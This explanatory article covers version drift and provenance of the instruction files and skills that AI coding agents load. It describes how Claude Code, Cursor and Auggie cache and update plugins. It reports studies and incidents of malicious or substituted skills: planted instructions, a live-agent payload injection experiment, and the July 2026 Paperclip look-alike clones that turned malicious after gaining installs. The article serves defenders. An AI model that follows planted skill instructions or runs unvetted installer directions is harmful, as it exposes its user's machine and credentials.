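# Version drift and provenance of the instructions AI agents load at runtime

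## What an agent reads before it starts work, and where the files come from

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work through a task in steps. It reads and edits files, runs commands or calls online services, and uses each result to choose the next step. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. A separate program, called the host program, collects the text the model works from (its context), sends it to the model, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are all host programs.

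Some of that context comes from instruction files, text files that an agent reads as directions for its work. Common names are AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. A line might specify two-space indentation or a test run before every commit. People save these instructions to avoid retyping them, and the host program reloads the files in each session. It usually loads a copy from the user's disk, while the original is stored elsewhere, often under someone else's control. Version drift is the growing difference between the copy an agent loads and the copy the author or operator thinks is in use.

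### How text in a file becomes an action

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The host program combines the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the project's instruction file and the programmer's request into one long text for the model. The model responds with a request to run the project's tests, because a line in the instruction file calls for it. The host program then runs the tests on the programmer's machine, under the programmer's account, perhaps after asking for permission. The instruction file thus affects what runs with the programmer's permissions, even though the file itself is never executed.

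An instruction file controls behavior less reliably than a program does. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration. Claude Code passes it to the model as a message after the system prompt, and the model may not comply, especially where instructions are vague or contradict each other. To rule out an action, an operator has to use the host program's settings or a hook, which is a script that the host program runs at a fixed point, such as before each file edit.

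The looseness also makes bad text hard to keep out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that a SKILL.md file carries directions and data in the same natural language, with nothing to separate them. A database can receive a query and the values users type into it through separate channels, but a host program has no second channel for a skill, so it has no basis for accepting the author's sentences while refusing a stranger's. If a skill includes scripts, only their output enters the context, so the model cannot detect an altered script whose output looks the same. Anthropic warns that plugins can run arbitrary code with the user's privileges.

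Li and colleagues also say that a skill's text has the same authority as the system prompt. That seems too strong for Claude Code, where the main text of a skill enters the conversation as a message, according to Anthropic's documentation. Where the text appears matters when a skill conflicts with what the user has just asked for, but it matters less when an instruction is outdated and nobody in the session contradicts it.

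### Files kept with a project and files from outside

AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are normally kept in the same repository as the code they describe. Anyone who fetches the latest code also gets the latest instructions, and the project's history records changes to both. OpenAI released the AGENTS.md format in August 2025 because Codex needed a predictable place to find coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. By 9 December 2025, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, according to OpenAI (2025). That day, OpenAI gave the format to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body for agent standards under the Linux Foundation.

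Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly in version 2.1.277, which dsebastien's *Claude Code Memory* dates to 18 September 2026. By default, it still reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. If a repository has both files, two host programs can therefore load different instructions for the same code. Anthropic offers an import line that makes CLAUDE.md pull in the current AGENTS.md. It also offers a migration command that appends a copy of AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md, but later edits to AGENTS.md don't update that copy.

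Skills usually travel further before an agent loads them. A skill is a folder holding a SKILL.md file and, often, scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December, according to an update to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The only required metadata is a name and a description, so a skill need not state its version or origin. The day after the standard came out, Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". It is less clear who governs Agent Skills than who governs AGENTS.md. Li and colleagues write that the Agentic AI Foundation now governs Agent Skills, but the foundation's founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) names only AGENTS.md, Block's agent goose and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for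 connecting agents to outside tools.

People often distribute skills inside plugins, which are installable directories that can also contain hooks, subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) and tool servers. A marketplace is a catalogue that lists plugins or skills and gives the location of each one. In August 2026 a group with members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common package format, Agent Plugins 1.0. The group deliberately left installation and updates, publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each host program (Kirschner, 2026, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*). A plugin can therefore move between host programs in the same format, while each program applies its own rules about where the plugin came from and when to replace it.

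The two families overlap somewhat. A team can commit a skill to its own repository, where it is distributed with the code like any other project file. But Claude Code does not load a CLAUDE.md at the root of a plugin as project context, so a plugin author has to put instructions in a skill or another plugin component.

### Descriptions first, bodies later

A user may have dozens of skills installed, and loading them all in full would fill the context with text irrelevant to the task. Host programs therefore load skills in stages, which the format's designers call progressive disclosure. At startup the model receives only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the body of that skill's SKILL.md. It loads reference files and scripts last, and only if the body points to them and the task needs them. Anthropic gives the example of a PDF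 skill that keeps its form-filling directions in a separate file, which the model opens only when it has a form to fill.

The stages differ greatly in size. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 SKILL.md files, puts the metadata at about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the body at under 5,000. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that staged loading used fewer tokens than loading every skill in full and improved reliability and the choice of skill, but increased delay.

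Because skills load in stages, the parts of one skill enter a session at different times. The model chooses skills by their descriptions, so an outdated description can keep a corrected body from ever loading. Anthropic documents that Claude Code does not re-read a skill file on later turns once the body has loaded, and that when it summarises a long conversation to save space, it re-attaches the skill text from the most recent invocation, up to the first 5,000 tokens. It does re-read the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after such a summary, so a long session can be following an updated CLAUDE.md and an outdated version of a skill.

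### One skill in five places

Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* uses the example of a skill called quality-review, which has the agent check code for bugs, security, performance and readability. The skill is part of a plugin labelled 1.0.0. Suppose the plugin's author keeps it in a public GitHub repository and somebody else runs the catalogue, which Claude Code supports. The author then corrects a sentence in the skill's SKILL.md file.

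The author saves the corrected sentence as a commit, a recorded state of the author's repository, and pushes it to GitHub. Anyone can read it there, but no agent is using it yet.

The marketplace catalogue comes next. In this arrangement, the catalogue file, marketplace.json, holds no skill text, only a pointer to the author's repository. The pointer may name a branch, which selects the newest commit on that branch, or it may pin one exact commit. With a pin, the correction is not passed on until the catalogue's maintainer edits the entry. Anthropic's community marketplace pins every plugin to an exact commit after automated validation and safety screening.

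Claude Code downloads a copy of the catalogue to the user's machine when the user adds the marketplace, and refreshes it when the user asks or when automatic updating is on. Anthropic turns automatic updating on by default for its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. A user who added a third-party catalogue in spring and never refreshed it may still have the spring list of plugins in autumn. If a plugin's files are in the same repository as the catalogue, as they are in Anthropic's tutorial, that user also has an old copy of the skill text.

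Claude Code then follows the pointer, fetches the plugin and copies it into the plugin cache, a folder on the user's disk. It does this at installation, and again at each update if the version counts as changed, which can depend solely on the author's label. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, each version gets its own directory in the cache, and after an update the old directory stays for roughly 14 days so that sessions already using it do not break. Some plugins skip the cache. For instance, if the user adds a marketplace from a local folder, Claude Code loads the plugins stored in that folder directly.

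The last place is the text in a running session. Claude Code reads each skill's name and description from the cached copy at launch, and reads the body when the model or the user invokes the skill. Automatic updates begin after a random delay of up to ten minutes from the start of the session, and the session keeps the versions it loaded at launch. The corrected sentence reaches the model after the user reloads the plugins or starts a new session.

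In Claude Code, when a plugin comes from a third-party marketplace on default settings, the author's push doesn't affect existing users until they update the plugin and then reload or restart. If the marketplace's catalogue pins a commit, its maintainer has to update the pin first. Other host programs may keep the files in fewer places or update them on different triggers.

### What it means for a copy to be the right one

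On Monday, quality-review's author publishes a SKILL.md with four review points and the version label 1.0.0. The author types this label, and nothing forces it to change when the content does. A commit identifies a version more reliably, because git, the system that keeps the repository's history, names each commit by a hash of its content and history. A digest identifies the version of a single file. It is a short value that a hash function computes from the file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. On Thursday, the author adds a fifth point, that the written review should leave out any passwords found in the code. The label is still 1.0.0, but the commit and the digest are both new.

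Meanwhile a reviewer at a company that uses the skill has received Monday's file from a colleague, approved it and written down its digest, but kept no record of where the colleague found it. On Friday someone at the company comes across a copy of the skill on a laptop and wants to know whether it is the right one. That could mean any of three things. Provenance is evidence of who made the file, from what source, and how it reached the machine. Integrity is the property that the bytes are the ones that were approved, which the reviewer's digest can settle. Freshness is the property that the copy is the latest one its publisher means people to use. A copy can have any one of these and lack the other two:

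| Copy on the laptop on Friday | Provenance | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft from Tuesday, with a record that Claude Code fetched it from the author's repository | Yes | No: the reviewer approved Monday's bytes | No: the author replaced it on Thursday |
| Monday's file, forwarded by the same colleague | No: nobody recorded its source | Yes | No |
| Thursday's text, from an unknown download site | No: nobody knows how it got there | No: nobody has approved it | Yes |

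The version label may be 1.0.0 in every row, so it cannot distinguish these copies. A copy with all three properties can still do harm if its author wrote a bad instruction and the reviewer missed it. Anthropic tells users that it cannot verify that plugins work as intended.

### Stale copies, forks and substituted copies

A stale copy is a genuine copy that its author has since replaced, such as Monday's file still in the plugin cache on Friday. Nobody has done anything hostile, and the file's digest matches the reviewer's record. But the agent may keep putting passwords into its reviews, because the sentence that would stop it is in a newer file.

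A fork is a copy that someone else maintains and may change. Another team might take quality-review, add its own house rules and publish the result under the same name. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) treats the metadata, the sections of the body and the bundled files as separate places where people can modify a skill. Editing the description affects when the agent uses the skill, editing the body affects what it then does, and editing a script affects code that the model may never see. Whether a fork is up to date is also ambiguous. It may match its maintainer's latest version and still lack Thursday's fifth point, which it gets only if that maintainer copies it over.

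A substituted copy is content that someone has put in place of the approved content without the approver's knowledge. An attacker who has taken over the author's account can do this, and the author can do it without bad intent by editing a skill after a company has approved it. Li and colleagues observe that host programs read a skill's folder without checking its files against the version that the user approved, so the replacement inherits the earlier approval. The replacement can have the right name, the expected label and the usual location on disk. It may well also be the newest copy, so a user who updates promptly to avoid stale copies will receive it sooner than one who does not.

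## How caches and version numbers keep old instructions in use

Claude Code checks for plugin updates by comparing version strings, and Anthropic calls the version a cache key. If the version on offer matches the installed one, Claude Code skips the update and keeps the copy on disk. The comparison may not take the wording of SKILL.md into account. An author can therefore publish a correction and a user can ask for it, but Claude Code may still report that the plugin is "already at the latest version" while the agent keeps following the old text.

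### How Claude Code works out a version

The version string can come from several places. For most plugins, Claude Code uses the first of these that it finds:

1. the version label in plugin.json, the manifest (a metadata file) that the author keeps with the plugin
2. the version label in the plugin's entry in marketplace.json, the catalogue file
3. the commit of the plugin's source, if the files come from a git repository
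4. a digest, if the plugin comes as a zip archive: the one pinned in the catalogue entry or, without a pin, the digest of the downloaded file, in either case cut to 12 characters
5. the word "unknown", for a package from the npm registry or a local folder outside any git repository

The order puts hand-typed labels first, which are the easiest to get wrong. Once an author has typed a label, Claude Code ignores the commit, even though a new commit would show that something had changed.

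An author may push unfinished work to a repository several times a day, and a version label lets the author choose which of those states users receive. Anthropic recommends labels for published plugins with stable release cycles, and recommends omitting them for internal plugins under active development. The label is a name for people to read, but users also receive an update only when the author changes it. An author who thinks of it only as a name has little reason to change it for a one-line fix.

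The "unknown" case looks worse. Taken literally, the rule gives every revision of such a plugin the same key, so users would keep the first copy they installed until the author added a label.

The label rule doesn't apply to some plugins. A marketplace entry can name a command that builds the plugin on the user's machine, and for these plugins Claude Code adds a short hash of the command's output to the label in plugin.json. The version therefore changes whenever the output does, even if the label stays at 1.0.0. According to Anthropic, the label also has no effect on updates to plugins from a marketplace hosted on claude.ai, Anthropic's web service, or to plugins that Claude Code reads directly from a local folder. Combining label and hash for git-hosted plugins would let updates reach users even when the author forgets to change the label, but authors would lose control over which commits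 reach users.

### One correction, three outcomes

Thursday's correction to quality-review added an instruction to leave passwords out of written reviews. Suppose the catalogue entry follows the newest commit on the author's main branch. One user installed the plugin on Monday, and on Friday refreshes the catalogue and asks for an update. Another user installs it for the first time on Friday.

| What the files contain on Friday | Version on Monday | Version on Friday | First user | Second user |
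|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Label 1.0.0 in plugin.json, unchanged | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | Keeps Monday's text | Gets Thursday's text |
| (b) No label in either file | Monday's commit | Thursday's commit | Gets Thursday's text | Gets Thursday's text |
| (c) New label 1.0.1 in the catalogue entry, old label 1.0.0 in plugin.json | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | Keeps Monday's text | Gets Thursday's text |

In case (a), the author has corrected the file on GitHub and may well think the problem is fixed, but the first user's agent can still copy passwords into its reviews. The second user has no cached copy, so Claude Code downloads the current files. Both users now have a plugin labelled 1.0.0, but with different instructions. If the first user reports the problem and the author tries to reproduce it with a new installation, the author will find nothing wrong.

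Case (b) works because the commit changes with every edit. Users therefore also receive an update when the author fixes a typo in a README or commits something by mistake.

Case (c) is harder to spot than (a), because somebody did change a label. The label in plugin.json overrides the one in the catalogue, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code does this silently. Anyone who reads the catalogue will see 1.0.1 and may conclude that the correction has gone out. The mistake is easy to make when the author and the catalogue's maintainer are different people, since the maintainer can edit only the catalogue.

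When the maintainer runs Anthropic's validator on a marketplace, it warns if the two labels differ, but only for plugins stored in the marketplace's own directory. The validator reads no files outside that directory, so it can't compare the labels when quality-review is in its author's separate repository.

Anthropic advises authors to change the version label in plugin.json at every release or to set no label, and not to set labels in both files. Omitting the label conflicts slightly with Anthropic's validator, which warns when a manifest has no version. In strict mode, which Anthropic suggests for automated tests, that warning makes the check fail. An author who follows that suggestion has to set a label and remember to change it. A release script that blocks publication of changed files under an old label would be a better safeguard than memory.

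The same rule can block updates for a company that runs early-access and stable releases of a plugin side by side. Anthropic suggests doing this through two marketplaces that point to different branches or commits of one repository. If plugin.json has the same version number in both releases, Claude Code treats them as identical and skips the update.

### When no update starts

A new version string has no effect until something makes Claude Code check for it. Whether it checks without being asked depends on the marketplace, and Anthropic documents these defaults:

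| Marketplace | Automatic updates by default |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's official marketplaces, apart from the two below | On |
| knowledge-work-plugins and first-party-plugins, both official names | Off |
| Marketplaces that the user adds from claude.ai | On |
| Anthropic's community marketplace | Off |
| Third-party marketplaces | Off |
| Local development marketplaces | Off |

A catalogue that a company publishes for its own staff also counts as "third-party", so automatic updates are off by default. If a security team corrects a skill in that catalogue and puts a new version number in the right file, it still can't assume that anyone has received the correction. Someone first has to turn on automatic updates for the catalogue or get each employee to update. There is a reason for this default, since automatic updates deliver a bad edit as quickly as a good one.

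Users can update plugins by hand, but no single command updates all of them. From the command line, a user can refresh the listings of every marketplace at once, but this leaves the installed plugins at their current versions. The similar-looking "Update marketplace" option in Claude Code's plugin panel refreshes one marketplace and updates most of the plugins installed from it.

Administrators can also stop plugin updates by accident. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* describes an environment setting that turns off automatic updates for Claude Code and all its plugins. A company might use it to keep everyone on a tested version of Claude Code, but this would also stop automatic updates to the plugins' instructions unless the company used a second setting that keeps plugin updates on.

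Anthropic acknowledges that automatic updates from private marketplaces may fail intermittently. Claude Code refreshes a marketplace in the background without git's credential helpers, the programs that supply stored passwords, so a pull from a private repository over HTTPS fails by default. Claude Code then downloads the whole repository again with the stored credentials, but the download can time out if the repository is large. Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that keeps the existing copy when the pull fails. The plugins then keep working, but they stay as they were at the last successful refresh. An SSH connection with a loaded key avoids the problem.

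Containers keep old copies in use by design. A container image is a packaged file system that a company can use to start many identical environments, often for automated tests. An administrator can install plugins into a seed directory while building the image, and Claude Code then uses those copies in place, with no download at startup. It never writes to the seed directory, and it turns off automatic updates for the marketplaces there. It also blocks manual updates and refers the user to the administrator. An image built on Monday therefore keeps Monday's copy of quality-review until someone builds a new image, even if the author changes the version label.

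For automated tests this is often what people want, because each run starts from the same instructions. But adding a newer seed directory doesn't always replace an old plugin. Claude Code searches seed directories in order and uses the first that contains the marketplace or plugin it needs. If an administrator places the newer directory after the old one, Claude Code still uses the old copy of any plugin that both contain.

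By contrast, a plugin's dependencies track the latest available version unless the plugin's author sets a version range, according to Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions*. A plugin can therefore stay on an old version while its dependencies update, a combination its author may never have tested.

### Old versions on disk and in open sessions

When Claude Code installs the corrected version, it marks the old version's directory in the cache as orphaned, and a 14-day grace period begins. The cleanup after that period runs only while the user has at least one plugin installed. If the user uninstalls their last plugin, the old directories stay on disk until they install a plugin again.

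An orphaned directory is mostly harmless. Claude Code's file-search tools skip it, so an agent searching the disk with them shouldn't come across Monday's instructions. Someone checking a laptop by hand may still find the old SKILL.md in the cache, but that doesn't prove an agent is still using it.

Open sessions matter more because they stay on Monday's version until a reload, and even a reload does not update every part of a plugin. A reload switches hooks and MCP tool servers to the new directory, except that in a session without an interactive terminal, the tool servers stay on the old path until the next session. Monitors, which are background commands that pass their output to the model, stay on the old version until the user restarts the session. After a reload, a session can therefore run the new version's hooks with the old version's monitor.

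Claude Code may also delay the reload itself. It normally reloads automatically when a user closes the plugin panel after making changes. If that would invalidate the prompt cache, which stores already processed context to make later requests cheaper, it warns the user and leaves the changes pending. The user can still force the reload, and if the pending change removes a dangerous instruction, doing so is worth one uncached request.

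### Cursor plugins stuck on an old commit

Cursor does not rely on the author's version label in the same way. According to a Cursor staff member in the forum thread *Plugin Update & Version Management*, Cursor fetches the user's plugin list at startup and whenever its window regains focus, finds the latest published revision of each plugin, downloads it and removes the old one. It names each cache folder after a git commit. An author who forgot to change 1.0.0 would still produce a new commit, so case (a) should not arise.

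Plugins that users added themselves from a GitHub address, however, got stuck on old commits. The first report, */add-plugin GitHub imports can get stuck on stale plugin versions*, concerned Cursor 3.8.22, a build from 22 June 2026. A user had installed a plugin from the company monk.io and found it on an old commit, although the repository had newer releases and Cursor's marketplace page showed a recent "last updated" time. Adding the plugin again did not help. Deleting the cached files did not help either, because Cursor recreated them after a restart and installed the same old commit. The marketplace also came back after the user removed it. Cursor staff reproduced the stale commit.

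A second user reported the problem in version 3.11.13, in the thread *Plugin marketplace sync is stale*. This user compared three copies of a plugin called zion-nocode:

| Copy | Version label | Commit date, 2026 | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository | 2.1.5 | 13 July | 0 |
| Cursor's local mirror of the marketplace | 2.1.3 | 12 July | 2 |
| Active plugin cache | 2.0.21 | 5 July | 6 |

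The user suspected that the mirror had stopped fetching from GitHub, but that can't fully explain the problem, because the mirror was well ahead of the cache. Cursor staff replied that this was a known bug in which Cursor tied the plugin to the commit that was current when the user first added it, and the "Update/Reinstall" button installed the same snapshot again. They suggested keeping a copy of the repository in Cursor's folder for local development plugins, which Cursor reads directly from disk. That avoids the old commit, but the user then has to fetch later corrections by hand. Staff gave no date for a fix.

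Two reports and a staff confirmation establish that the bug existed, but not how many people it affected. It is serious because neither side could easily see it. Cursor didn't display the installed version or tell users when a newer one was available, so a user had to look up the folder name in the cache and compare it with the repository. Claude Code does list each installed plugin's version, although in case (a) that version would be misleading.

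Updates to other Cursor plugins are delayed for other reasons. Cursor reviews every update to its official marketplace by hand before publishing it, so a correction can be on GitHub for some time before users get it. For a team marketplace imported from GitHub, an administrator has to turn on automatic refreshing or start a refresh by hand. Cursor then re-indexes the repository at most once every ten minutes. Cursor staff recommended team marketplaces to authors who want to distribute updates outside the official one, saying that updates to team marketplaces work as intended. However, they called automatic refreshing unreliable for repositories on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service.

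Most of this detail comes from staff answers to users. In another thread, *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, a user pointed out that Cursor's documentation explained how updates were reviewed but not what happened on a developer's machine afterwards. The user also asked whether Cursor keeps or overwrites local edits to an installed plugin.

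Auggie, the command-line agent from Augment Code, updates marketplaces in the background by default when it starts in its terminal interface, with a 15-second time limit. It notifies the user when an update succeeds but only logs failures, so someone who sees no message can't tell whether there was nothing new or the update failed. If a slow network makes updates time out, a company could have old plugins for weeks without anyone noticing.

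The common package format that Kirschner described leaves updates to each host program, so it does not solve these problems. If an author published one corrected plugin for all three programs, whether a user received it could depend on a label in Claude Code, how the user first added the plugin in Cursor, or a 15-second limit in Auggie. To confirm that a correction arrives, authors would do well to test an update from the old version in each program, since a clean installation would hide most of these faults.

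### New skills with old software inside

Even the newest version of a skill can contain outdated material. A skill's scripts often rely on dependencies, which are software packages written by other people, and the skill's files may specify an old version of one. A user who updates the skill then gets the old package again.

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this across ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. They downloaded all 48,682 listed skills in March 2026 and looked for unintentional flaws. They first screened the skills with automated tools, then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by their four main detectors and ran a sample of the skills to test whether an agent could trigger the flaws.

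Most of the skills declared no dependencies. The scanner could work out exact package versions for 3,128 skills. Of these, 1,555 used at least one version with a publicly listed vulnerability, which is 49.6% of the skills the scanner could assess but only 3.2% of the registry.

Of those 1,555 skills, 1,217 (the 78.3% that the study highlights) had at least one vulnerability that was already public on the day the author first published the skill. In npm, someone usually discovers the flaw after a project has adopted the package. Here the flaw had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed release of the package already existed in 98.6% of cases.

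The 78.3% figure is probably somewhat too high. When an author named a package without a version, the scanner chose one at the time of the scan, so the flagged version was not always one the author had specified. The share falls to 57.1% (435 of 762 skills) if we count only versions that authors had pinned, which is a safer measure of what authors themselves did.

Of the vulnerable exact versions in Python dependency files, 85.8% came from five authors who had listed everything installed on a machine instead of only the packages their skills needed. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. Pinning exact versions makes an installation repeatable, but it also preserves whatever was out of date when the author made the list.

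Six months later, the researchers fetched the current dependency files of the 1,279 affected skills that ClawHub still listed. They could check 16,153 pairs of a skill and a known vulnerability. The vulnerability remained in 88.7% of the pairs, and skill authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7%. Many of the affected skills were still being maintained, as 55% had received a new version in the meantime, compared with 43% of all skills. A user who installed every update promptly would still have had nearly all of the vulnerable packages.

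In Claude Code, an unchanged version label can also keep a plugin's old JavaScript dependencies in use. Claude Code installs these packages when it creates a version's cache directory, using the exact versions listed in the plugin's lockfile. If an author fixes the lockfile but leaves the plugin's label at 1.0.0, existing users get neither the new lockfile nor the new package.

### Which old flaws an agent can reach

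A vulnerable package on disk is dangerous only if something uses the faulty part. Li, Guo and colleagues found that only 24% of the pairs they examined involved a package that the skill loaded when it ran. The rest were development tools, test files, or packages that the skill's author had listed but never used. The researchers also checked the function named in each vulnerability report and found that input from an agent could reach it in 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). Fifteen of those were exposed only if the user's machine also held a particular file of stored login details.

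Flaws in the skill authors' own scripts were fewer than dependency vulnerabilities but much easier to reach. The manual review confirmed 315 skills in which input from an agent could run as a command or as code. In an isolated test environment, the researchers exploited 21 of 22 flaws of this general kind, but none of 14 dependency vulnerabilities. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

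The researchers then gave 200 skills with suspected flaws in their scripts to a live agent, which also read outside content containing planted instructions. A harmless test payload ran in 97 of the 200 cases, but nearly always in the agent's own command shell before the skill had started. It reached a flaw in the skill in only 10 cases (5.0%). When the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that passes a skill's arguments as plain text, the payload ran only in those 10 cases. That fix belongs in the host program, so updating a skill would not have provided it. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was old by 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

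These results suggest that registries and users should worry less about a long list of dependency warnings and more about old scripts and instructions. A bad sentence in SKILL.md can affect the model much more directly than a faulty function in a package, because the model reads the sentence each time the skill's body loads, while the function does nothing until something calls it.

The study's researchers also searched for risky installation instructions, such as directions to download a script and run it immediately. They estimated that about 910 skills had one in SKILL.md and about 40 had one in a separate installer script. Host programs don't run those installers automatically, but an agent may act on what it reads in SKILL.md. If an author removes such an instruction but forgets to change the version number in plugin.json, existing Claude Code users will keep loading it.

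## Forks, look-alikes and several copies under one name

Updating the quality-review skill changes only one copy. The same laptop may hold others, perhaps one a developer saved by hand in spring, one in a project's repository and one inside a plugin. Users and models pick a skill by its name and description, which the copies usually share. Which copy an agent follows can therefore depend on where the host program looks first.

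### Several copies on one machine

Host programs look for skills in several places so that people can share some and keep others to themselves. A skill in the user's folder is available in every project, while a skill in a project's folder is available to everyone who works on that project. An organization can also install skills on all its employees' machines, and plugins include their own. Some folders serve more than one program. Codex and Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI both read a folder named .agents/skills, and Cursor reads Claude Code's skill folders as well as its own. Editing a skill for one program may therefore change what another program does.

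Suppose a developer saved Monday's quality-review in the user folder, and the team later committed Thursday's text, with the line about passwords, to the project. Both copies have the same name. Going by the programs' documentation in early 2026, the result depends on the program:

| Host program | Rule for skills with the same name | Text the developer's agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The organization's copy comes first, then the user's, then the project's | Monday's |
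| Gemini CLI | The project's copy comes first, then the user's, then one from an extension | Thursday's |
| Codex | Keeps both and can list both | Either one, depending on which the user or the model picks |

Neither fixed order is plainly better. In Claude Code, a user's personal copy of a skill overrides a repository's copy with the same name. This protects users who open a stranger's repository, but a forgotten personal copy also keeps them from getting their team's corrections. In Gemini CLI, the repository's copy overrides the personal one, so users get their team's corrections, but a stranger's skill can also override their own.

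The Claude Code case is hard to diagnose because the developer can open the project's SKILL.md, see the line about passwords and reasonably assume that the agent has read it. The agent of a colleague without a personal copy does read that line, so the two developers may get different reviews of the same code and blame the model.

Claude Code avoids this collision for plugin skills by putting the plugin's name before the skill's, as in Anthropic's example, quality-review-plugin:quality-review. A plugin therefore can't silently replace a user's own skill. But the model may still be given two skills with almost the same description, and their names don't show which text is newer. If it uses the personal copy, updating the plugin makes no difference. The prefix doesn't identify the publisher either, because the plugin's author chose it.

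A host program could warn the user when two skills share a name but have different digests. Both files are on disk, so the check would need no outside reference. Until then, the simplest remedy is to delete the spare copy, or rename it if someone still needs it.

### Catalogues that nobody chose

Users can also end up with a marketplace they never picked. Claude Code registers Anthropic's official marketplace the first time someone starts it interactively. A project's settings can add others once the user trusts the project folder, so a team doesn't have to send every new colleague a list of marketplaces to install. But people who agree to trust a folder are probably thinking about the code in it, and may not realise that they are also accepting a marketplace whose contents can change later.

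Claude Code identifies a marketplace by the name its maintainer writes in the catalogue file. Each user can have only one marketplace under a given name. According to Anthropic, adding a second replaces the first.

Two companies could easily both name their plugin catalogue "company-tools", an example name in Anthropic's documentation. A contractor who works for both would lose the first company's catalogue when adding the second's. The install instructions in the first company's handbook identify a plugin by its name and its catalogue's name, so they would now lead to the second company's catalogue. If that catalogue had a plugin with the same name, the contractor would get the wrong one without seeing an error. An attacker could cause the same confusion deliberately by publishing a catalogue under the same name. The catalogue's web address would be a safer identifier, although it is longer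 to type and changes if the company moves its repository.

Anthropic reserves 16 marketplace names for itself, including claude-plugins-official and agent-skills, and blocks imitations such as official-claude-plugins. Marketplace names also can't contain control characters or characters that change text direction, which could make one name look like another on screen.

Claude Code checks the reserved names every time it loads a marketplace. Before version 2.1.205, a marketplace that a user had already registered kept loading even if its name was later reserved. The stricter check can also block legitimate marketplaces. "Healthcare" became a reserved name in that version, so a hospital's marketplace with that name would have stopped loading until users added it again under another name.

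The list doesn't protect company-tools or the name of a popular independent author. A plugin's display name offers no protection either, because Claude Code doesn't use it to look plugins up, so two plugins can show users the same one. It can contain any capitals and spaces. The author's name and homepage are also just fields that someone fills in.

If a Claude Code plugin depends on a plugin in a different marketplace, installation fails unless the first plugin's marketplace lists the other marketplace as allowed. A look-alike therefore can't be installed as a dependency of a plugin from another marketplace without that permission.

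### Good reasons to keep a fork

Most reasons for copying a skill are ordinary. A company may want quality-review to check for its own logging rules. That change would be useless to anyone else, so the original author has no reason to accept it, and the company keeps a fork.

Authors also abandon projects. If quality-review's author stops answering and another developer continues the work, only the fork receives corrections. A marketplace maintainer can then point the existing entry to the fork, so users get it under the name they already know. This is convenient but hides the change of author. Anthropic's catalogue format also lets a maintainer record a plugin's new name, so that Claude Code moves existing users across automatically. Renaming seems preferable here because users can at least see that something has changed.

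A private mirror is a copy of a skill that a company keeps on its own server. The company can review the skill once and keep it available even if the author deletes the repository. Claude Code can install plugins from a private package registry or from a zip file on an internal server, so it can use a mirror without special setup.

A mirror is easier to check than an adapted fork. It should be byte-for-byte identical to the original at some commit, so comparing digests is enough. An adapted fork is supposed to differ, and a mismatched digest can't show whether the difference is a deliberate local change or an attack. Whoever maintains the fork should record the original repository and the commit they started from, so that a reviewer can read only the changes and see which later corrections the fork lacks. Giving the fork a new name would also avoid the lookup problem.

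### Imitation in bulk

Public registries can multiply copies of a skill without its author's involvement. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both build their listings mainly by crawling public repositories, and neither requires skills to pass a central review. They can therefore list a skill that its author never submitted, and they can list a fork in the same way as the original.

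The researchers collected 98,380 skills from the two registries in January 2026. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the free-form text, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials and monitored what happened. Of the candidates, 762 triggered at least one warning sign, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious.

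One actor made 54.1% of the 157 skills, or about 85, by imitating brands with a template. Once an attacker has a working template, making another fake takes little more than changing the name. The 157 skills are therefore far from 157 independent attacks, and a registry that found one of these fakes could have looked for others with the same structure.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills were 0.16% of the collection, which is probably an underestimate. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, and each container stopped after 60 seconds. A skill that was clean in January and turned malicious in March wouldn't appear in the count. The total of 98,380 is the sum of the two registries' listings, so a repository that both indexed may be counted twice. The registries or their hosts removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of the researchers' reports.

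### The Paperclip clones

In July 2026 an attacker published clean copies of an AI tool's skills and made them malicious once they had users. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular tool whose repository includes a set of skills. The real project's GitHub organization is paperclipai. The attacker registered getpaperclipai and a similar web domain, and copied the project's entire source code into the fake organization. The copied skills then appeared on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

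| Date, 2026 | What happened | State of the cloned skills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker created the look-alike organization and copied the project | Same as the originals |
| 5 July | skills.sh showed the first installs, with 2,264 for one skill | Same as the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the copied Paperclip program | Same as the originals |
| 11 July | The attacker put an identical malicious setup guide in seven places | Malicious |
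| 30 July | The attacker added code that ran automatically when someone installed the copied program | Malicious |
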